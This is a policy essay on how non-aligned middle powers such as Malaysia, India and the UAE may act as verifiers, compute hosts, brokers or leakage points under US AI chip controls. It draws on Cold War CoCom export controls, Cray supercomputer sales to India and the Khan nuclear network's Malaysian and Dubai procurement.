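# Non-aligned middle powers in frontier AI governance: verifiers, compute hosts and leakage points

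## What is controlled, and what a third country can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the computing needed to train and run them. American and Chinese companies build almost all of these models, but firms in Malaysia, Indonesia, India, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies also buy the chips used for them, house the chips in data centres, rent them out and sometimes pass them on. These countries are middle powers, which are too weak to set the rules alone but have enough wealth, territory, skill or diplomatic weight to affect them. They are also non-aligned, meaning that they have no alliance with either the United States or China. Governments pursue this policy with varying conviction, and some rely heavily on American arms.

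A non-aligned middle power might check whether the two powers keep an agreement on AI, carry proposals between them, host AI computing hardware, or turn out to be a place where controls fail. Which of these roles it can play depends first on what governments control.

### Why governments control chips

A trained AI model is a large file that anyone with a copy can duplicate and send abroad without a customs inspection. The research behind it spreads through papers and through engineers who change jobs. Compute, the processing power of advanced chips, is easier to restrict because chips are manufactured goods with a maker, a buyer and a shipping record.

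A few companies dominate the supply of chips for training large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China makes its own AI chips, which limits what pressure on these firms can achieve, but a government that can influence them can still affect most of the world's supply.

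Developers also need many chips close together. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. It adds that those chips will leave the project exposed to American jurisdiction, even if its data and owners are Japanese. Five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. A site with a hundred thousand such chips draws well over a hundred megawatts. It needs a substation and a cooling plant, and is hard to hide from the host government or from satellites.

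In June 2026 the US government tried to control AI models directly. According to Brookings, an export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Checking hardware at the border is crude, but it does not require a company to know every user's nationality.

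Controls on chips have their own weaknesses. A server fits on a pallet, and smugglers can ship it almost anywhere with a false invoice. A company can also rent chips in another country over a network, known as remote access, and use their computing power without moving the hardware. The US government addressed this practice in a rule of November 2026. Chip controls also cannot recall a model that its developer has already released for anyone to download.

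### How American law reaches third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. These answers determine whether the exporter needs a licence. If it does, the regulations state whether officials will lean towards approval or refusal.

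Many countries have rules like this for goods that leave their own ports, but the American rules still apply after the goods have left. Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur buys a server full of Nvidia chips from a factory in Taiwan and later sells it to a company in Shenzhen. The second sale is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and it needs an American licence even if neither the server nor the seller has ever been in the United States. A sale to a new customer inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence, for instance if the new customer has its headquarters in China.

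Three provisions give Washington this reach. Goods of American origin stay under the regulations wherever they go. A foreign product comes under them if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually a quarter. The third and most powerful is the foreign direct product rule. Under it, some foreign-made goods need an American licence for certain destinations or recipients if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chips nearly always meet this technical condition, because their designers use American software and every leading chip factory runs American machines.

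Officials sort destinations into lettered country groups. Group A holds close partners, Group D countries that raise concerns about security or the spread of weapons, and Group E the targets of the strictest embargoes. A country can belong to several subgroups at once. Washington used subgroups of D when it widened its chip controls in October 2023. Among the middle powers, the new licence requirement covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but not Malaysia, Indonesia, India or Singapore. Washington eased the UAE's position in 2026. The Entity List instead names specific foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, and officials refuse licences by default for many of them.

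The dates that matter for AI chips are these:

- **October 2022.** Washington requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and writes a new foreign direct product rule to catch chips from factories abroad.
- **October 2023.** It tightens the technical thresholds, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to pass under the old ones, and extends the requirement to more than 40 further countries and to firms with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
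- **January 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which covers the whole world.
- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announces, two days before companies have to comply, that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and intends to rescind it.

The Diffusion Rule was the one attempt to set third countries' access to chips by a general formula. It gave eighteen allies and partners in a top tier almost unrestricted access. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, stayed in the bottom tier. Everyone else, including Malaysia, Indonesia, India, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, went into a middle tier. Each country in that tier was limited to roughly 50,000 chips of the leading 2023 type over three years, with extra room for companies that accepted American security conditions. The officials who dropped the rule complained that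 it demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. Without it, these states' access has depended much more on deals between governments. Washington also changes its own terms. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip for China and later reversed the decision.

Enforcement is the weak point of these controls. The US government can fine a foreign trader, put it on the Entity List or prosecute anyone who comes within reach of an American court. But it needs the local government's help to search a warehouse in Johor or Dubai, and that government is entitled to ask for a reason to cooperate.

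### Denial regimes and agreed limits

What is controlled and what a third country can do both depend on the kind of rule. A denial regime, such as the American chip controls, is a set of controls by which one state or group withholds technology from a rival that has not agreed to them. An agreed limit is a restriction that the rivals have accepted and that someone can check they are following.

Washington sees the trader who sells servers to a Chinese firm as evading controls, while Beijing sees ordinary commerce that a foreign government has no business forbidding. The sale may be lawful where the trader lives, unless the trader lied on a customs form or the government has adopted controls of its own. Calling that country a loophole therefore describes it from Washington's side. Even if Washington is right and denying chips to China is well worth the trouble, the word obscures the burden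 on the third country, which loses sales, pays for inspectors and annoys a large trading partner while most of the security gain goes to others.

A third country will usually want something in return for cooperating. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo that draws on a workshop of experts from civil society, industry and academia, discusses exchanging assured access to frontier AI for commitments on safety and security. The memo casts doubt on this bargain because many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust they will rely on leverage instead of promises.

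The incentives change under an agreed limit. If the United States and China each agreed to limit the compute used to train a single model, each would worry that the other was hiding chips in a third country such as Indonesia or the United Arab Emirates. Both would want that country to keep accurate records and employ competent inspectors. Each might still hope for lenient treatment, but it could hardly ask for this in public, and a country that is lenient towards one power will soon be suspected of being lenient towards the other.

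Real arrangements can mix the two. States that renounce nuclear weapons by treaty accept inspections, which is an agreed limit, while the main supplier countries withhold technology from states outside the treaty. An AI agreement would probably also leave some states outside and deny them technology. Whether a particular rule is agreed or imposed depends on whether the state subject to it has accepted it. China has not accepted the American chip controls. At the end of 2026, agreed limits on frontier AI between the United States and China are still only proposals.

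### Four roles and their tests

A verifier checks whether others keep an agreed limit and reports what it finds. It needs the right to enter sites, read records and return at short notice. It also needs technical skill, because a hall of servers looks much the same whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Both sides must accept the verifier, and it must be independent of both. Acceptance does not guarantee independence. Two rivals may each accept a state because each believes it can pressure that state, but such acceptance will end at the first unwelcome finding. Independence is hard for a country whose own data centres depend on American licences. A denial regime has no verifier in this sense, because an inspector who reports only to the side that wrote the rule is helping to enforce it.

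A state might pass all of these tests and still be unwilling to take part. The Stanford memo reports that discussions of AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies focus mainly on dependence, market concentration and subordination. Many governments there see large cross-border dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons, as remote.

A host is a state on whose territory sensitive equipment stands, whoever owns or controls it. It must protect that equipment against theft and sabotage and, in some regions, against missiles. Legal control must also be clear, with agreement in advance on who may inspect the machines, who may order them switched off and which courts hear disputes. The host also needs a reliable supply of electricity, cooling and replacement chips, which most hosts have to import. Under a denial regime, a host is expected to keep one side out. A contract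 written for that purpose may forbid the inspections by both sides that an agreed limit might require.

A broker carries proposals between rivals or convenes them, without checking compliance. It needs less independence than a verifier, but it must have something both sides want, such as a discreet channel, a respected venue or influence over other governments. The assets usually attributed to middle powers may not be enough, because an asset that interests one power will secure a deal with that power but does not by itself give a state anything to offer as a go-between. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data, and gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples of things the United States wants. It adds that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers and customers diversify after the first threat.

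A leakage point is a place through which a controlled good or service reaches someone the controls are meant to exclude. Governments do not seek this role, but it arises when private firms have the opportunity to divert controlled goods or services, can profit from doing so and face weak enforcement. Busy ports and data centres provide the opportunity. The profit comes from the gap between a chip's price on the open market and its price where the controls apply, so stricter controls increase it. Enforcement can be weak because officials are corrupt, but also because the law does not cover the activity, the customs service is small or the ministry sees no reason to act.

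One country can fill several roles, and each affects the others. A country that hosts many chips trains the engineers it would need as a verifier, but it also creates opportunities for leakage. If it accepts American conditions to host the chips, it may reduce leakage but become less credible to Beijing as a verifier.

### Where six states stand

Membership of international groups gives a first, rough indication of acceptance and independence. Two of the groups are new and concern AI directly.

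Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains of AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The declaration is non-binding, as Singapore Law Watch noted when Singapore joined the first signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best available forum of its kind. The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, a separate and looser text, has 35 signatories. It covers light regulation, joint research and wider access to compute, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

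In November 2026 ten of the partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*). For India, Singapore and the UAE, signing is a step towards adopting a denial policy as their own. It makes them harder for China to accept as neutral and, if they act on the declaration, less likely to be leakage points.

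China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Its stated purpose, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing ceremony, but Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch of 9 November, reported that China had become the first state to ratify the agreement and that the organisation now had 38 founding members. The foreign ministry emphasised practical cooperation and training for poorer countries.

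The older groups are looser still. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961, brings together states that stood outside the Cold War blocs. BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies that Brazil, Russia, India and China started in 2006 and have since expanded.

| State | Non-Aligned Movement | BRICS | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Member | Partner country from January 2025 | Not a member as of June 2026 | Founding member, July 2026 |
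| Indonesia | Member | Full member from January 2025 | Not a member as of June 2026 | Founding member, July 2026 |
| India | Member | Founding member | Signed February 2026 | Not among the 29 founders of July 2026 |
| Singapore | Member | Outside | Signed December 2025 | Not among the 29 founders of July 2026 |
| UAE | Member | Full member from January 2024 | Signatory; also signed the San Francisco Declaration | No reported signature |
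| Saudi Arabia | Member | Status disputed | Not a member as of June 2026 | No reported signature |

Some entries should be read with caution. A survey of BRICS from Fudan University counts Saudi Arabia as a full member from January 2024, but Riyadh long declined to confirm that it had joined. The gaps in the Pax Silica column are based on the membership Combs (2026) reported in June in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Malaysia's WAICO entry is based on Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, who lists it with Indonesia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar and notes India's absence. Fudan University (2026) names Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and others as later signatories, but none of the six.

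All six states belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so that column does not distinguish them. BRICS membership does not predict much either, since India and the UAE belong alongside China but have also joined the American supply-chain group. The newer groups divide the six more sharply, with Malaysia and Indonesia in one, India, Singapore and the UAE in the other, and Saudi Arabia in neither.

### What "hedging" means

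Writers on middle powers usually call this behaviour hedging. In international relations, the term describes policies between balancing against a strong power and siding with it. A hedging state takes steps that partly offset one another, such as military ties with one power and investment from its rival, because it does not know which will prevail or how either will behave, and it wants to be able to reverse its choice if it guesses wrong. Neutrality is a legal status that carries duties, and non-alignment is a declared refusal to join a bloc. A state can hedge whether or not it claims to be neutral or non-aligned.

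In writing about AI, "hedging" has a narrower meaning. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging, which it defines as drawing on AI capabilities from several countries as insurance against instability. By this definition, a government that runs American models in its ministries and Chinese ones in its schools is hedging, regardless of which agreements it has signed. The broader diplomatic sense is more useful for the four roles, because acceptance and independence depend on commitments as well as purchases. Indonesia's signing in Shanghai, for example, involved no chip purchases. The minister who signed on the president's orders spoke of economic development and the UN's development goals,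 Antara reported.

Hedging between the United States and China suits a broker, who needs access to both governments. It is less clear that it qualifies a state to be a verifier. A state that could lose US licences and Chinese markets may be scrupulously fair, or it may be afraid of both governments.

Hedging may also be getting harder. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, and Brookings quotes its warning that nobody can combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers with no connection to Beijing.

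## Cold War computer controls: neutral traders and a supercomputer for India

The American chip controls have a Cold War precedent. From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies withheld militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Some of its longest arguments were about computers and about the countries that stayed outside it, because a computer that members refused to sell to Moscow might still get there through Stockholm or Vienna.

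### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and in its early years it was secret and had no official name. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists: munitions, nuclear goods, and "dual-use" goods, which had both civilian and military applications and included computers.

The more advanced an item was, the more say the other CoCom members had over its sale, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies report. The most advanced items were under a general embargo. An exporter who wanted an exception had to persuade its own government, which then needed the consent of every other member. For less advanced items, the government only had to give CoCom 30 days' notice, and for the least advanced, it could approve the sale itself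 and report it afterwards. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

Members also had to be unanimous to take an item off the list. The National Academies argued in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, another chapter of the same report, that this damaged the whole system, because a single objection could force the other governments to formally keep a control they no longer believed in and might enforce carelessly. The members argued for ten years about which computers to deny the Soviet military before they compromised and lifted controls on the less powerful ones.

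Sales inside the West needed paperwork too, since a buyer in Copenhagen could resell to Leningrad. Before a sale, the buyer's government issued an import certificate, usually with a pledge that the goods would not go on to a forbidden destination. After the goods arrived, it issued a delivery verification. The seller's government therefore relied on officials in the buyer's country to know their own traders, and sometimes they did not. A CoCom paper that the CIA has since released describes a fraudulent transaction involving two CoCom members, Turkey and Greece. In March 1959, a ship left Turkey with 6,704 tons of boracite, a boron mineral, covered by an import certificate from the Bank of Greece. Nobody could trace the Greek importer's exact address.

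Few governments inspected the goods after delivery. The United States tried to track them by requiring a US licence for re-exports, and its chip controls now depend on the same claim to jurisdiction. Most of the other leading members would not help enforce the licence requirement, and Canada, France and Britain passed laws to protect their sovereignty from it.

### Neutral Europe's unwritten agreements

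Sweden and Switzerland worried CoCom because traders could re-export American goods through them, and because their own factories made many of the products that CoCom's members no longer sold to the East. The European members were also reluctant to embargo anything that the Soviet Union could buy from a neutral country.

Both countries refused to join. *No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), which draws on Western archives, shows that the US government delayed or blocked their purchases of American goods until they agreed to cooperate. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a Swedish state secretary and later head of the United Nations, reached an unofficial agreement with the American ambassador. Sweden would not re-export American strategic goods, and would avoid selling its own to the East where possible. A month later the Swiss accepted the Hotz-Linder agreement, an oral understanding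 that limited many of their strategic exports to an "essential" level.

Austria was still partly under Soviet occupation and Finland bordered the Soviet Union, so both were less free to cooperate. American screening committees in Vienna and Helsinki monitored shipments with quiet help from local officials. Finland prevented re-exports of Western goods but kept selling Finnish tankers and copper to the Soviets.

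Secrecy suited everyone involved, since Washington cared mainly about what the neutrals did and the neutrals cared about how it looked. Swedish firms had instructions to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials when they turned down an Eastern order. But the neutrals bargained alone, whereas small CoCom members could join forces against an American proposal. Denmark, a CoCom member, kept a fairly independent trade policy, while Sweden made extensive concessions though not formally bound by CoCom. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings in Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. The neutrals did keep some commercial advantage, supplying roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist Europe during the Korean War.

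Jensen-Eriksen concludes that the neutral traders failed the test of neutrality. They reduced leakage but gave up some of the independence that a verifier needs. Secrecy compounded the problem, because the Soviet government could not tell how far the cooperation went and had good reason to suspect the worst.

### The VAX shipment of 1983

*Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still described Swedish and Swiss cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable. A shipment of computers tested that cooperation in 1983.

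The machines were VAXes, powerful minicomputers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that Digital had apparently delivered them to South Africa, and that somebody then shipped them to northern Europe. On 9 November 1983 West German customs officers detained equipment from the shipment in Hamburg. Four more crates turned up in the Swedish port of Helsingborg, where police and customs officers watched them. In December Sweden barred the computers from going on to the Soviet Union, according to The New York Times' *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet* (1983).

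CoCom's certificates were of little use here because they tied a buyer to a declared destination, and Sweden was only a stop on the way. A customs officer in a transit port normally has no reason to open a crate addressed to somewhere else, so a seizure depends on a tip-off and on a government willing to act on it. The law at issue was also American. Regan (1983), in *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, thanked West Germany's finance minister on behalf of the US Treasury for detaining equipment travelling "in violation of U.S. law". West Germany belonged to CoCom, but Sweden was neutral and still chose to help enforce another state's controls.

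Other machines were not intercepted. Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, had been on a government blacklist of high-technology customers since 1981. Time reported that he still bought two VAXes from Digital's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled, and that those computers went missing. Papers at the Computer History Museum concern a briefing at which officials of an unnamed government agency told two Digital employees that the Soviet military was using a diverted VAX. Tech Monitor reported that the Defense Department traded the seized computers to the US Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences.

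### Better licences for comparable controls

At a high-level meeting in February 1985, CoCom members discussed the diversion of goods in transit. Later that year Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act so that the US government could offer countries outside CoCom licensing treatment similar to a member's if they adopted comparable controls.

CoCom wanted five things from such a country, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) sets out:

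- import certificates and delivery verifications;
- control over re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries;
- control over exports of its own equivalents;
- cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment;
- help with enforcement, including the policing of transshipment (moving goods through a third country) and free-trade zones.

In return, American exporters could send some controlled goods there without an individual licence, or get a licensing decision within 15 days (30 if officials needed longer). There were nine such benefits, which Washington granted in stages. Switzerland received its first in June 1986, and Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Austria followed in the second half of 1987. By late 1990 Switzerland and Finland had eight of the nine, Austria four, Sweden three and Singapore two.

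This bargain was more respectable than the 1951 one because a government could defend it at home as a trade concession. Austria had adopted a formula that did more to protect its neutrality. It controlled re-exports on the country of origin's terms and left Austrian products unrestricted. In principle, an Eastern supplier could have asked for the same treatment. Most agreements with the European neutrals went only about this far, and in 1987 the National Academies found that none came close to meeting all of Washington's conditions.

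Only the United States offered the rewards, and an exemption from its controls was useful only to countries that bought from it. The other CoCom members imposed no real penalty on a country that refused, and most had little to relax because they rarely restricted trade with such countries anyway.

Singapore's two benefits still marked a change. A CoCom survey of about 20 countries outside the group had placed it with Malaysia and India among those that did not share CoCom's aims and applied few or no controls. India received none of the nine benefits, although American exporters did need Indian import certificates. The Nippon Foundation lists the European neutrals Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland among the founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser export-control group that followed CoCom.

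### Toshiba, Kongsberg and leaks from inside

The National Academies' 1987 report called the surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system. But the most notorious leak of the period, revealed the same year, came from two member states.

Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker and Kongsberg a Norwegian engineering company. In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links bought four computer-controlled milling machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million. They could shape propellers 30 feet across, smoothly enough to make submarines quieter. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, Japan's trade ministry was falsely told that the machines were a simpler model for a civilian electricity project. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two firms had colluded in the deception.

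For more than three decades, Japanese licensing officials had largely trusted firms to fill in their applications truthfully, the National Academies noted. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, a CIA officer recalled that Norway admitted violations in early 1987 and that Japan did so by that July, after months of foot-dragging. By then about six years had passed.

US intelligence found that Soviet agents got most of the Western technology they acquired in the five years to 1982 through Western Europe and Japan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This does not establish that CoCom members leaked more readily than outsiders, because Western Europe includes the neutrals. Members also made and traded most of the controlled goods, so they would account for most of the leaks even if they were more careful than anyone else. But the affair does show that joining CoCom did not make a country safe,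 since the Soviet buyers could deal directly with the manufacturer and did not need a neutral port.

Membership mattered more after the violation was discovered. Toshiba Machine had broken rules that Japan had accepted, so Japan could hardly dismiss the American complaint as interference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that the country had tightened enforcement significantly within about a year. In a paper since released by the CIA, the US administration cited the Japanese and Norwegian reforms when it argued against mandatory trade sanctions. Sweden was not a member, so it was doing the United States a favour when it stopped the VAXes.

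### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted to import one of the fastest computers in the world and keep it. It had tested a nuclear device in 1974, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union. Nuclear suppliers did not make an exception for India until 2008. India said it wanted the computer to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines needed more than 150 hours.

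The two governments spent a year deadlocked over safeguards, the inspections and physical measures meant to show that the machine did only what India had declared. American officials feared that it would help design nuclear weapons or break codes, or that its technology would reach Moscow. They wanted Americans to operate it and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty. A tentative agreement in December 1986 reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had some leverage because it was also considering a Japanese model.

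Choosing the machine took longer. India asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, priced at $20 million. *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the XMP-14 had previously gone only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. In a letter held by the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had just told President Reagan that the supercomputer and a fighter aircraft project had acquired "a special symbolic status". A minister assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller model met the country's needs and used an identical processor.

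The computer went to the NCMRWF, India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, which inaugurated it in March 1989. India owned the machine, but the terms of sale barred its use for space and nuclear research. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. In 1992 the Indian press reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. The newspapers complained of American highhandedness, but Cray's officials cited the reports as evidence that the safeguards worked.

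Both had a point. The restriction held the only time anyone is known to have tested it, but it did so by letting a foreign government decide which Indian engineers could use an Indian computer. Supervised hosting is likely to keep producing such incidents, because the supplier has little evidence that the safeguards work until they stop someone, and stopping someone shows the host's public that the supplier is in control. The supervision also served only Washington, so India gained experience of a supplier's conditions but not of inspecting on behalf of two rivals.

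### The second Cray and PARAM

A university is harder to supervise than a weather centre, which has one main job, so unusual work there is fairly easy to notice. India also ordered a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and the company built it in about 1990. Two years of dispute over safeguards followed. The US government proposed to station Cray representatives at the institute, and India refused, according to Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*. India gave up the purchase in December 1992. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reported that the $10 million machine was on the floor of Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where engineers were using it to test spare parts.

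American officials disagreed about whether anyone could police a shared computer. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that when they considered the sale of a Cray to Israel, one opponent called safeguards "impossible with such wide access". The Energy Department came to support the sale, reasoning that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be detected if they used smaller computers of their own.

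Simple checks proved difficult too. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Commerce Department had checked 104, or about 27 per cent, of the 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that required a visit after shipment. Every result was described as favourable. However, a visit can confirm where a computer is, but not what it has been used to calculate. Establishing that requires usage records and somebody whom the supplier trusts to read them, which is presumably why Washington wanted Cray's people in Bangalore.

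Meanwhile, India was building its own machines. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, in November 1987 and gave it about $10 million. Its engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available processors so that each worked on part of a problem. They introduced the computer, called PARAM, in 1991. It cost about $350,000, and by early 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. A Cray manager complained to Auerbach that the US government had essentially created a competitor.

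The refusal of the XMP-24, the years of haggling and the restrictions on the Cray that India received probably did more to speed up India's supercomputing work than to start it. A timeline in the Archives at NCBS, a research centre in Bangalore, shows that India's National Aerospace Laboratories had a parallel-computing project in 1986, before Washington had settled which Cray India could have. PARAM came out more than a year before the Bangalore deal collapsed. The restrictions kept the American computer out of weapons research, but India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group built supercomputers for the strategic work that the restrictions ruled out.

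Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against such sales, still thought the policy vindicated because India had been left with an inferior machine. Auerbach's report seems to contradict him, putting the latest PARAM at 28 times the power of the Cray that India had agreed to buy, but that figure probably compares theoretical peak speeds, and users got less. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on moving the weather centre's forecasting programs to PARAM, said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the programs had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. Bhasin had since joined Cray's parent company, so both men had a commercial interest in the dispute. Better evidence comes from the nuclear research centre, whose head of computing told Martin and Raghuram in 1996 that it planned to buy a Cray for high-speed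 jobs because its own machines would need modification.

Washington relaxed its computer controls in 1996, and American companies then supplied the Bangalore institute after all. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* lists machines from Digital and IBM. By December 2000, Congress's auditors at the GAO had judged the remaining controls ineffective. Their report, *Export Controls* (2000), also examined how users could cluster ordinary computers into powerful ones.

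PARAM's designers could avoid American supervision because they could buy the parts freely. The chip controls since 2022 cover the parts themselves, so a government that dislikes the conditions on American AI chips, such as those now in force in the Gulf, cannot assemble an equivalent from unrestricted American components. It can accept the conditions, make do with less computing power, or try to buy from China.

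## Dubai and Malaysia in the Khan nuclear network

Like PARAM's designers, Abdul Qadeer Khan relied partly on goods that anyone could buy. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, set out to sell Libya a complete enrichment plant. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and trading companies in Dubai sent them on.

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits easily. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and a plant needs thousands of centrifuges. The same kind of machine can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

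### The Libyan order

The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) is the fullest account of the Malaysian part of the network. The police began their inquiry after CIA and MI6 officers visited them in November 2003. They had company records for the factory, but for much of the rest they relied on B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was a close associate of Khan and had reason to play down his own part.

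According to Tahir, Libyan officials asked Khan for centrifuges at a meeting in Istanbul in 1997. More meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai. Khan told Tahir that uranium gas went by air from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001, and that some complete centrifuges, possibly a Dutch-designed model called the P-1, followed in 2001 or 2002.

The network had to find manufacturers for the rest of the plant. In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a summary of a study he edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Fitzpatrick (2007) counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with Khan, and called the Libyan project a "globalized supply chain". Khan was to have the components manufactured, assemble them elsewhere, and then install and run the centrifuges outside Tripoli.

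Tahir first planned to make components in Turkey. In 2001 he took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a new subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group. Its factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had about 30 permanent staff. In April 2002 Urs Tinner, whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, joined SCOPE as a technical consultant on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner imported machine tools, mostly from Britain and France, and recommended the purchase of aluminium bars and tubes. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of the aluminium, which was not a controlled item, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm.

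Tinner took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file.

SCOPE made 14 types of component for one order worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time. The police found that it sent them to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. But a delivery note from August 2002 names another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, and Tinner had redirected those goods to a third company. None of the shipping papers the police found mentioned Libya.

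Tahir then sent five containers from Dubai on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched it in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated the containers. The components were in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The police inventory adds up to 25,442 aluminium parts, including 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests the shipment was for about 2,200 centrifuges. It did not include the rotors, the parts that spin.

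Tahir said that the same ship was also carrying a Turkish supplier's aluminium casting and dynamo for a Libyan centrifuge workshop, and that nobody stopped them. Two weeks after the seizure, he arranged for electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to go to Libya through Dubai, and they arrived too.

### Why nobody looked

Nuclear smugglers already knew Dubai well. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* records that in 1982 a West German dealer sent 70 tons of Chinese heavy water to Dubai, of which 60 went on to India and 10 to Argentina. Tahir told the Malaysian police that in the mid-1990s he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

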